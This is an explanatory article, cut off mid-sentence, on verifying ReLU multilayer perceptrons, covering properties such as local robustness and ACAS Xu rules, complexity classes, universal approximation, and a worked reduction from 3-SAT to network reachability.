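# Why multilayer perceptrons can encode NP-hard problems, and what that means for verifying neural networks

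## What is a multilayer perceptron, and what does it mean to verify one?

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, and applies layers of arithmetic to produce numbers that represent a class label or a recommended action. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic from examples, so nobody decides in advance what the network will do on other inputs. Verifying a network means proving or disproving that a stated condition on its output holds for every input in a stated set. This is NP-hard in general, which roughly means that no known method does it quickly for every network.

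### Layers and ReLUs

Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix A and adds a bias vector b, which is an affine map, then applies a fixed nonlinear activation function f to the result. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as the function f(Ax + b) and a network as a chain of such layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. The network's depth is the number of hidden layers, and a hidden layer's width is the number of units in it.

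The most important activation function for verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which applies max(0, t) to each unit's input t separately. A ReLU is off and outputs 0 when its input is negative, and is on and outputs the input unchanged when it is positive. Without a nonlinear activation function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single affine map.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand:

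- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

For the input (3, 1), the differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are 2 and −2. The first ReLU outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so y = 2. For (1, 4), the differences are −3 and 3, so the ReLUs output 0 and 3, and y = 3. At most one ReLU has a nonzero output for any input, and the network computes |x₁ − x₂|.

### Properties

A property of a network f is a statement of the form "for all x in X, f(x) is in Y", where X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. For the two-ReLU network, let X be the set of inputs with both coordinates between 0 and 1. Then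 the property "y is at most 1" is true, but "y is at most 0.9" is false because (1, 0) is a counterexample.

Nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a cat, so "the network recognizes cats correctly" is not a property in this sense. Researchers instead verify narrower conditions that they can state mathematically. Some, including Albarghouthi, think choosing the right conditions is harder than checking them.

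The most studied condition is local robustness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a network δ-locally-robust at an input c if it assigns the same label to c and to every input whose coordinates each differ from c's by at most δ. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits labels an image c as a 7. The image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With δ = 0.1, X is the set of all images in which every pixel lies within 0.1 of its value in c, and Y is the set of outputs in which "7" has the top score. The property covers infinitely many images, but all of them are near copies of c. Proving it would not show how the network treats a 7 in someone else's handwriting, or that its label for c is correct.

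The other standard example comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first kept its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Because certified avionics hardware might not have room for that, they explored replacing the table with 45 small MLPs that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs:

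- the distance to the other aircraft, the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to one's own
- one's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The lowest score indicates the best advisory.

One rule that Katz and colleagues checked covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its precondition is that the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. The intruder's relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, nearly a half turn, so the two aircraft face each other. One's own aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved the rule for all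 42 networks to which they applied it. The rule covers only the advisories. Whether an aircraft that follows them avoids a collision also depends on how aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left to later work.

### Counterexamples, proofs and tests

Reachability is the question of whether some allowed input produces an output in a given set. If that set is everything outside Y, the answer is yes exactly when the property is false, so a program that answers either the reachability or the verification question also answers the other, with yes and no swapped. Most tools work on the reachability question. Katz and colleagues had their program look for an input that violates each rule, with "SAT" (satisfiable) meaning that it found one and "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) meaning that none exists. The annual competition for such tools uses the same convention. Its specification files describe counterexamples,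 and a property holds if nothing fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The two answers need very different evidence. A single counterexample proves that a network violates a property, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Katz and colleagues found one for a rule about an intruder with a large vertical separation, after a previous advisory of "weak left". The rule allowed only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again, but their program produced an input for which the network scored a different advisory best. When two tools in the competition disagree about a property, the organizers accept the reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample, since that is easy to check.

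Proving a property means showing that no input in X violates it. Proving that y is at most 1 for the two-ReLU network takes two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which cannot exceed 1 − 0 = 1. If x₂ is larger, the same argument applies with the coordinates exchanged. These two calculations cover infinitely many inputs because the network is affine within each case.

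Testing cannot do this, however many inputs the tester tries. Bollig gives a network with two inputs, three ReLUs and untidy weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and remarks that it is unclear what it computes. For the positive inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so a tester might well conclude that it returns roughly the larger input. But at (−10, −20) it outputs 10.061, although the larger input is −10. The output can never fall below 0.07, because the last layer's weights are all positive and its bias is 0.07.

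More tests would have caught that error, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Testing only the highest and lowest allowed values for each pixel in the image of the 7 would require 2^784 images, a number with 237 digits, and would still leave out every value in between. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that a network with continuous inputs has no faulty behavior.

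### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Neither quality is enough alone, because a program that returns "unknown" for every property is sound, and one that returns "true" for every property is complete.

Many useful verifiers are sound and incomplete. A simple one follows ranges of values through the network. In the two-ReLU network, inputs between 0 and 1 put each difference between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, is between 0 and 2. The method can't prove that y is at most 1, though this is true, because the ranges don't capture the fact that the two ReLUs are never positive at the same time. Albarghouthi calls such methods approximate verification, as opposed to complete verification, which encodes the network's behavior exactly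 as a system of constraints and solves it.

Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, is an exact verifier. They proved that its deduction rules are sound and complete, but their implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can make it unsound. The program can also run out of time before reaching an answer, as it did on one property that covered nearly the whole input space of a single ACAS Xu network.

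### P, NP and the worst case

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to answer a yes-or-no question grows with the length of the question. For verification, the length is the number of digits needed to write down the weights, the biases and the property. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of that length.

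The class NP contains the problems in which every yes-answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Reachability for ReLU networks is in NP because an input that reaches the forbidden set is such a proof. The class coNP contains the problems in which every no-answer has a short, checkable proof. Verification is in coNP because a counterexample proves that a property fails. Nobody knows of a kind of proof that is always short when the property holds.

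The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. For example, setting a to false and b to true satisfies both "a or b or not c" and "not a or not b or c". With three variables, there are eight different clauses that mention all three, and no choice of values satisfies all eight because each choice makes exactly one clause false. Here too, one example is enough to establish a yes, while establishing a no with n variables requires ruling out all 2^n candidates.

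Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions, which are polynomial-time translations of every instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. If 3-SAT reduces to reachability, then a fast method for reachability would also give a fast method for 3-SAT, so reachability is at least as hard. A reduction from reachability to 3-SAT would show only that reachability is no harder than 3-SAT. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, reducing it to another problem is enough to show that the other problem is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues describe verifying properties as NP-complete, but they are referring to the search for a violating input. In the terms used here, reachability is NP-complete and verification is coNP-complete.

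A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would prove that P equals NP. Most theorists doubt that the two are equal, but the question was still open in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

All these statements concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, no algorithm can be both correct and fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem. NP-hardness describes a whole family of instances as their size grows. It does not apply to a single instance, such as checking one property of one ACAS Xu network, because the correct answer is one word and some very short program prints it.

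Some large instances of NP-complete problems have been solved. Eurasia Review describes an instance of the travelling salesman problem in which the goal was to find the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003. Proving that no shorter one exists took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine.

Faster worst-case algorithms may not help with any instance that someone wants to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic presented algorithms for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than the exponential growth of earlier algorithms. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives the running time as 2^O(n/√log n) for n variables and a proportional number of clauses, where the O hides a constant factor. This is still far more than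 polynomial. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that algorithms of Anthropic's type give no improvement on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

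## In what sense can a network represent an NP-hard function?

MLPs can approximate any continuous function, a fact known as universal approximation. Satisfiability is a function too. Its input is a formula written in bits, and its output is 1 if some choice of true/false values (an assignment) makes the formula true, and 0 if none does. Putting these together suggests that verification is NP-hard because a network can contain an NP-hard function. That explanation runs together three different statements:

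- For each input length, some network decides satisfiability for every formula of that length. This is true, but the network may be exponentially large.
- Networks of polynomial size decide satisfiability at every length. This is probably false, though nobody has proved that it is.
- Networks of polynomial size check whether a given assignment satisfies a given formula. This is true, and the proof is elementary.

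The hardness of verification comes from the networks that check.

### The universal approximation theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with one hidden layer and a continuous sigmoidal activation function σ, meaning that σ(t) approaches 1 as t grows and 0 as t falls. With N hidden units, such a network computes

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

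where the w's and α's are weights and the b's are biases. Let g be any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive error. Cybenko proved that some choice of N, weights and biases keeps G(x) within ε of g(x) for every such input.

In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved a version in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* for any activation function that rises from 0 to 1 without decreasing, even if it jumps. Their theorem extends to ReLUs because ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is such a function. It is 0 up to t = 0, rises to 1 at t = 1 and stays there.

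Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function exactly when the activation function is not a polynomial. The condition is necessary because if σ is a polynomial of degree k, every sum of the form above is a polynomial of degree at most k, and such polynomials cannot approximate every continuous function. The biases also matter, because without them a network that uses the sine as its activation function computes only odd functions and so cannot approximate the cosine.

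Extra layers relax the condition. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves that for a broad class of feedforward networks, a non-affine activation function is enough. Squaring, for example, fails with one hidden layer, but the degree can grow with depth because squaring twice gives a fourth power. Networks of limited width are also universal if they can be arbitrarily deep, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* by Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025).

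None of the three classic theorems limits the size of the network. Cybenko's theorem allows any number of units, with weights of any size, and he strongly suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues left open how many units a given accuracy requires.

The theorems also give no practical way to find the weights. Cybenko's proof assumes that the networks cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction, without computing any weights. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper does not concern learning. Finding weights that give the right output on every training example is a separate computational problem, known as the loading problem. DasGupta (1995) notes that linear programming solves it in polynomial time for a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum reaches a set level and 0 otherwise.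 The loading problem is hard for recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back in as inputs.

Approximation is also a weak guarantee for a classifier. The output of a network with a continuous activation function cannot jump from one class to another, so the network gets some points near the boundary wrong. Cybenko showed that the total volume of these points can be made arbitrarily small, but the theorem does not limit where they are. Random tests would probably miss them, though any of them could be a counterexample.

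### A lookup table for any Boolean function

A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. It has only 2^n possible inputs, so a network can match it exactly. Let p be one of those inputs, with k bits equal to 1. A unit with input x can add the bits of x where p has a 1, subtract the bits of x where p has a 0, subtract k − 1, and apply a ReLU. If x equals p, the result is k − (k − 1) = 1. Each bit where x differs from p lowers the sum by 1, so the unit outputs 0 for every other input.

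The function is the sum of such units, one for each input on which it is 1. For example, the exclusive or of two bits is 1 on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its two units are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), as in the network for |x₁ − x₂|.

A network built this way is a lookup table with one hidden unit for each input on which the function is 1. If the function is 1 on more than half of its inputs, the network needs fewer units if it lists the inputs on which the function is 0 and subtracts the total from 1. One hidden layer of 2^(n−1) ReLUs is therefore always enough. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives the same bound. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, extend the idea from bits to all the numbers that a computer can store at a given precision. Their network has a spike at every possible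 input, scaled to the function's value there. They call the worst-case number of parameters "wildly infeasible".

Most Boolean functions need networks of exponential size, however the networks are designed. Each of the 2^n inputs can have either output, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits. There are fewer than 2^m strings of fewer than m bits, so networks that take fewer than 2^n − 10 bits to write down can compute less than one in a thousand of these functions.

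For n = 20, 2^n is 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 kilobytes, which is smaller than a typical photo file. For n = 100, it is about 1.3 × 10^30 bits, enough to fill about 160 quadrillion one-terabyte drives. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) uses the same count to explain why universal approximation theorems cannot guarantee networks of feasible size. It points out that beyond n = 260, a typical function needs more bits than there are atoms in the universe.

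Circuit theorists had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. Shannon showed in 1949 that most Boolean functions of n inputs need about 2^n/n logic gates, and Lupanov showed in 1965 that about that many are enough for every function (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004, *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*). For n = 20, that is roughly 52,000 gates. This is consistent with the bit count, because recording where a gate gets its inputs takes about n bits in a circuit of that size.

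The counting argument applies to most functions, but it does not show that any particular function is among them. Satisfiability is far from typical. Suppose that a formula over v variables is written with one bit for each possible clause of three different variables, and that the bit is 1 if the formula contains the clause. With three variables, the only unsatisfiable formula is the one that contains all eight possible clauses. A single ReLU then decides satisfiability:

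1 − ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + … + c₈ − 7)

With more variables, a network can check every assignment at once, using one hidden unit for each. An assignment satisfies the formula if the formula contains none of the clauses that the assignment makes false. The assignment's hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of those clauses' bits, so it outputs 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. One more ReLU can then detect whether any hidden unit outputs 1.

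With ten variables, 3-SAT has 960 possible clauses, so a lookup table could need up to 2^959 units, but a network that tries every assignment needs only 1,025. With 100 variables, that network needs 2^100 + 1 units. The subexponential 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 would give smaller networks for sufficiently large formulas, but their size would still not be polynomial.

### Could small networks decide satisfiability?

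Suppose that for each input length n, a network decided satisfiability, and that its size, including the digits of its weights, never exceeded some fixed power of n. A computer could run these networks in polynomial time, since each layer takes only multiplications, additions and comparisons. So a polynomial-time program could decide satisfiability if it were given the right weights for each input length.

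Complexity theorists call the class of problems with such solutions P/poly. A problem is in P/poly if a polynomial-time program can solve it given an "advice" string whose length is polynomial in the input's length and whose content depends only on that length. Here the weights are the advice. Because every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, all of NP would be in P/poly if small networks could solve satisfiability.

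P/poly is larger than P because the advice need not be computable. Beame and Sabharwal point out that P/poly even contains undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve. For example, let the answer for every n-bit input be 1 if the nth computer program halts and 0 if it runs forever. One bit of advice is enough for each input length, and a network for that length can ignore its input and always output that bit. But no algorithm can compute that bit for every n.

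Proving that P and NP differ would therefore not rule out small networks for satisfiability. The chapter on circuits in *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) opens with Richard Karp and Richard Lipton's description of this possibility. Even if P differs from NP, there might be, for each input length, a very short program that solves every satisfiability instance of that length in quadratic time.

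The main evidence against it is the Karp–Lipton theorem. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether there is a y that makes a formula true. It seems harder to decide whether, for every x, there is a y that makes a formula φ(x, y) true. Further alternations of "for every" and "there is" give the levels of the polynomial hierarchy.

If small networks could decide satisfiability, they could also find satisfying assignments by fixing the variables one at a time and checking after each choice that the remaining formula is still satisfiable. The question about φ would then be equivalent to asking whether there is a small network C such that, for every x, φ(x, C(x)) is true. This puts "there is" before "for every". Repeating the swap would reduce any number of alternations to two, so the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider that unlikely.

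Nobody has proved that satisfiability has no polynomial-size networks. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Much weaker statements are hard to prove too. In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) explain that we would settle a long-standing open problem about circuits made of threshold units if we found an explicit Boolean function that no ReLU network of polynomial width, constant depth and reasonably short weights can compute. They note that no strong lower bounds are known even for three-layer circuits of this kind.

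Theorists have unconditional results in narrower cases. *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions* (Williams, 2018) shows that some functions need more than polynomially many ReLUs in a single hidden layer. These functions lie slightly outside NP, because checking a proof of a yes-answer can take a little more than polynomial time. Krishnan and Mossel proved a bound for deeper networks by requiring the output to be an exact real number. Their function assigns a prime to each of n input bits and multiplies the square roots of the primes whose bits are 1. A network of constant width can compute it with about n layers, but a network of polynomial width needs at least about n/log n layers. If the output only has to be correct to polynomially many digits, a threshold circuit of polynomial size and constant depth is enough.

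Threshold units with Boolean inputs gain nothing from real-valued weights, even though a real number has infinitely many digits and could encode an entire lookup table. Krishnan and Mossel use the classical result that any threshold unit with m Boolean inputs can be rewritten with integer weights of about m log m bits.

Infinite precision makes recurrent networks more powerful. In *Some Structural Complexity Aspects of Neural Computation*, Balcázar, Gavaldà and colleagues (1993) describe a type of recurrent network that, in polynomial time, is as powerful as an ordinary computer if its weights are rational, and as powerful as polynomial-size circuits (again P/poly) if they are arbitrary real numbers. Siegelmann (1993) concludes that even networks with real weights are unlikely to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, because the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse almost completely.

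### Small networks can check a solution

Checking whether an assignment satisfies a formula only takes the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", and one ReLU can perform each of them on bits:

| a | b | not a: ReLU(1 − a) | a and b: ReLU(a + b − 1) | a or b: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The "1 −" in the formula for "or" needs no unit of its own, because the next layer's affine map can include it.

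A Boolean circuit is a network of such gates, in which each gate reads input bits or the outputs of earlier gates. Any circuit can be turned into an MLP as follows:

1. Give the inputs level 0, and give each gate a level one higher than the highest level among the things it reads.
2. Put each gate in the hidden layer with the same number as its level, using the ReLU formula from the table.
3. If a gate reads a bit from further back than the previous layer, add units that carry the bit forward. ReLU(a) does this, since it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.
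4. Set the weight between any two unconnected units in neighboring layers to 0.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute the circuit "(a and b) or c". The first hidden layer has h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1) for the "and" gate and h₂ = ReLU(c) to carry c forward. The second has h₃ = ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂), and the output is y = 1 − h₃. For a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the hidden units output 1, 0 and 0, so y = 1. If b changes to 0, they output 0, 0 and 1, so y = 0.

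The table shows that a layer that receives the right bits passes on the right bits, so by induction on the layers, the construction is correct for every circuit. For a circuit with n inputs, s gates and d levels, each hidden layer has at most n + s units, so the whole network has at most d(n + s). If each gate reads at most two bits, all the weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1. A program can write the network down in polynomial time.

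Kratsios and colleagues make the same kind of replacement for many gates, including maxima, medians and fixed-precision arithmetic. Krishnan and Mossel give a compact version for threshold units with integer weights. Let z be the weighted sum minus the threshold. Since z is a whole number, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. So two ReLUs can check a condition such as "the chosen items together weigh no more than 50 kilograms".

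Networks can also imitate whole programs. Kratsios and colleagues use a ReLU network of roughly quadratic size to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for a limited number of steps. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) proves that networks of polynomial size can express every efficiently computable function, even if the activation function is squaring. Every problem in NP has a polynomial-time check by definition, so a polynomial-size network can perform that check.

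For 3-SAT the network is very simple. It has one ReLU for each possible clause, to detect whether the formula contains the clause while the assignment makes it false, and a final ReLU that outputs 1 if this never happens. The table compares the number of ReLUs it needs with the two ways of deciding satisfiability outright:

| Variables | Bits in the formula | Lookup table, at most | Trying every assignment | Checking one assignment |
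|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 960 | 2^959 | 1,025 | 961 |
| 20 | 9,120 | 2^9,119 | 1,048,577 | 9,121 |
| 100 | 1,293,600 | 2^1,293,599 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 1,293,601 |

### How a network that only checks makes verification hard

The checking network takes a formula and an assignment as input. Fixing the formula input to a particular formula φ leaves a smaller network that takes only an assignment. The property "for every assignment, the output is 0" is false exactly when φ is satisfiable, because a counterexample is an assignment that satisfies φ. A polynomial-time verifier could therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

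The network evaluates one assignment at a time, and each evaluation is fast. The search through 2^v assignments comes from the property, which has to hold for every assignment. The difficulty of verification therefore doesn't depend on whether small networks can decide satisfiability.

The argument so far covers properties whose inputs are all 0s and 1s. The gates can output fractions when their inputs are fractions. For example, the "and" of 0.75 and 0.75 is 0.5. A proof for properties over continuous ranges must also handle such inputs.

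The universal approximation theorem does not imply any of this. A reduction must construct the network in polynomial time, but the theorem neither bounds the network's size polynomially nor gives a method for finding its weights. A lookup table would not work as the checking network for φ, because filling it in would mean testing all 2^v assignments, which already determines whether φ is satisfiable. The table could also be so large that a verifier could try every input in time polynomial in the table's size.

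A family of networks can be universal and still easy to verify. Lookup tables, for example, can represent every Boolean function, and a program can verify a property of one by going through its rows. Similarly, every continuous function has ReLU approximations that simple range-based methods can verify.

The hardness doesn't depend on universal approximation either. Networks whose weights and biases are all integers are not universal approximators, because they output an integer when all the inputs are 0 and so can't come within 0.4 of the constant function ½. Verifying them is still coNP-hard, because they include every network that the circuit construction produces.

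## How does a Boolean formula become a network that is hard to verify?

If inputs can take any value in a continuous range, a network built to check assignments might accept an input such as (½, ½, ½), which doesn't correspond to any assignment. A full proof that verification is hard has to rule this out.

The claim is that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. An instance consists of a network, linear inequalities that define the allowed inputs, and linear inequalities that define the target outputs. Bollig encodes the constants, which are all rational, as binary numerators and denominators, so every instance has a definite length. Translating 3-SAT into reachability shows that reachability is NP-hard, and finding a short proof for every yes-answer shows that it is in NP.

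The translation below follows *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), but adds a constant to the output so that the target is the number of clauses.

### Clause gadgets

A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with one input for each variable. Each input is between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Each clause has a gadget, which is a small part of the network that performs one logical step.

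Let l₁, l₂ and l₃ be the values of the clause's three literals. The value of a variable is its input x, and the value of a negated variable is 1 − x. The clause gadget is the earlier ReLU formula for "or", with three inputs instead of two:

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃)

If the three values add up to 1 or more, the ReLU outputs 0 and c = 1. Otherwise, the ReLU outputs 1 minus the sum, and c equals the sum.

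The cap at 1 matters because the network will add up the results for all the clauses. Without it, a clause with three true literals would count three times and could make up for two clauses with none.

Negations need no extra ReLUs, because 1 − x is affine. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", the input to the ReLU is 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃), which simplifies to x₃ − x₁ − x₂.

This gadget can give the wrong output when inputs are fractions. Two literals with the value ½ add up to 1, so c = 1 although neither literal is true. The property can't exclude all fractional inputs, because it restricts inputs with linear inequalities, and if two points satisfy those, so does every point on the line segment between them. For example, an input set that contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) must also contain (½, ½). The network itself therefore has to penalize fractions.

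### Binary gadgets

For each variable, the network has a binary gadget:

b(x) = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½

As in the network for |x₁ − x₂|, the two ReLUs together compute a distance, here between x and ½. This distance is ½ at x = 0 and x = 1, so b(x) = 0 at both points. Between them the distance is smaller, so b(x) is negative, reaching its minimum of −½ at x = ½. The penalty for a fractional input is therefore its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1.

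### The whole network

The output of the network is the sum of all the gadgets:

g(x) = c₁ + … + c_m + b(x₁) + … + b(x_n)

The allowed inputs are the box [0,1]^n, in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. On this box, g reaches m exactly when the formula is satisfiable:

- Suppose that an assignment satisfies the formula. Set each input to 1 if its variable is true and to 0 if it is false. Every clause has a true literal, so every clause gadget outputs 1. Every binary gadget outputs 0, so g(x) = m.
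- Suppose that g(x) = m for some x in the box. No clause gadget can exceed 1 and no binary gadget can exceed 0, so the sum is m only if all of them are at their maximum. The binary gadgets are at their maximum only if every input is 0 or 1. The inputs are then an assignment, and because every clause gadget outputs 1, this assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause.

Each kind of gadget is easy to maximize on its own. The clause gadgets all output 1 at the midpoint of the box, whatever the formula is, and the binary gadgets all output 0 at every corner. Finding a single input that maximizes both kinds is hard.

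The box is also necessary because a binary gadget can be positive outside it. For example, an input of 2 gives b(2) = 1, which could make up for a failed clause.

The network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU for each of the m clauses and two for each of the n variables, or m + 2n in all. The output layer adds and subtracts the ReLUs' outputs and adds the constant m − n/2. The weights are all −1, 0 or 1, and a program can write them by reading the formula once, so the translation takes polynomial time. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses gives a network with 300 ReLUs, the same number as an ACAS Xu network. A modern satisfiability solver would easily solve a formula that small, but the translation works the same way for formulas of any size.

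The proof therefore needs only one hidden layer, and the problem remains hard even under tighter limits on weights and width. For instance, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole assignment in the base-4 digits of a single number.

### A satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one

The formula "(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)" has two clauses and three variables, so its network has eight ReLUs. The clause gadgets simplify to

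- c₁ = 1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)
- c₂ = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

The formula is satisfiable if g reaches 2.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | c₁ | c₂ | Sum of the binary gadgets | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

At (1, 0, 0), both ReLUs in the clause gadgets output 0, so g = 2 and the assignment satisfies the formula. At (1, 1, 0), all three literals of the second clause are false, so the input to its ReLU is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1 and c₂ = 0. At the midpoint, both clause gadgets output 1, but each binary gadget subtracts ½.

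This formula has a satisfying assignment, so the answer is the same with or without the binary gadgets. The gadgets change the answer for the formula containing all eight clauses on three variables, which is unsatisfiable because every assignment makes exactly one clause false.

At the midpoint, every literal has the value ½, whether or not it is negated. The literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so all eight clause gadgets output 1. A network with only clause gadgets would reach the target of 8, and a verifier would wrongly report that the formula is satisfiable. With the binary gadgets, g is 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 at the midpoint and 7 at each corner of the box.

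### Near misses

In this example, no other point in the box gives a higher value of g than the corners do. More generally, if a formula is unsatisfiable and each of its clauses contains three different variables, g never exceeds m − 1 on the box.

To see why, we can round each coordinate of any x in the box to the nearer of 0 and 1. Because the formula is unsatisfiable, the resulting assignment makes all three literals of some clause false. Before rounding, each of these literals had a value equal to the distance its variable moved, so this clause's gadget outputs at most the sum of the three distances. The binary gadgets for the same three variables subtract exactly that sum, so the clause and its variables contribute at most 0 in total. The other m − 1 clauses contribute at most 1 each.

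The maximum of g is therefore either exactly m or at most m − 1, so the reduction tolerates small numerical errors. If a floating-point program returns an input with g(x) = m − 0.001, rounding that input gives an assignment that satisfies the formula.

The gap also shows that local robustness is hard to verify. We can build a classifier that scores "accept" as g(x) and "reject" as the constant m − ½, and outputs the label with the higher score. At the midpoint of the box, g is m − n/2. With at least three variables this is at most m − 1.5, so the label is "reject". The box is the set of inputs within ½ of the midpoint in every coordinate. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every input in the box has the label "reject", so the classifier is locally robust at the midpoint with δ = ½. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment has the label "accept", so the classifier is not robust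 there.

A distance of ½ is large for an image whose pixels range from 0 to 1, but the argument works for any distance. For δ = 0.1 around an image p, we can replace each input xᵢ with ½ + 5(qᵢ − pᵢ), where q is the image the classifier receives. This change is affine, so it alters only the weights and biases of the first layer.

### Why reachability is in NP

An input that reaches the target is the obvious short proof of a yes-answer, and Katz and colleagues used this to argue that reachability is in NP.

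The argument has a gap because Katz and colleagues did not show that, whenever some input reaches the target, an input with reasonably few digits does too. Inputs are lists of real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits. For other networks this can fail. If a unit squares its input, only √2 and −√2 give an output of exactly 2, and neither can be written as a fraction.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, used a different proof of the yes-answer: the activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU is on or off. It takes one bit per ReLU, so it is always short. A computer can check a pattern by writing down a list of constraints:

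1. For each ReLU that the pattern marks as on, its input z must be at least 0 and its output must equal z.
2. For each ReLU that the pattern marks as off, z must be at most 0 and the output must be 0.
3. The values must also obey the network's affine maps, the inequalities for the allowed inputs and the inequalities for the target.

Once the activation pattern is fixed, all these constraints are linear, so linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether they have a solution. If an input reaches the target, the constraints for its activation pattern have a solution. Conversely, any solution includes an input that reaches the target, because the constraints force each unit to output what it would output in the network. If z is exactly 0, the ReLU outputs 0 either way, so the pattern can mark the unit as on or off.

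In the two-clause example, the input (1, 0, 0) turns on the ReLUs for x₁ − ½, ½ − x₂ and ½ − x₃. The other five can count as off. With this pattern fixed, the output simplifies to

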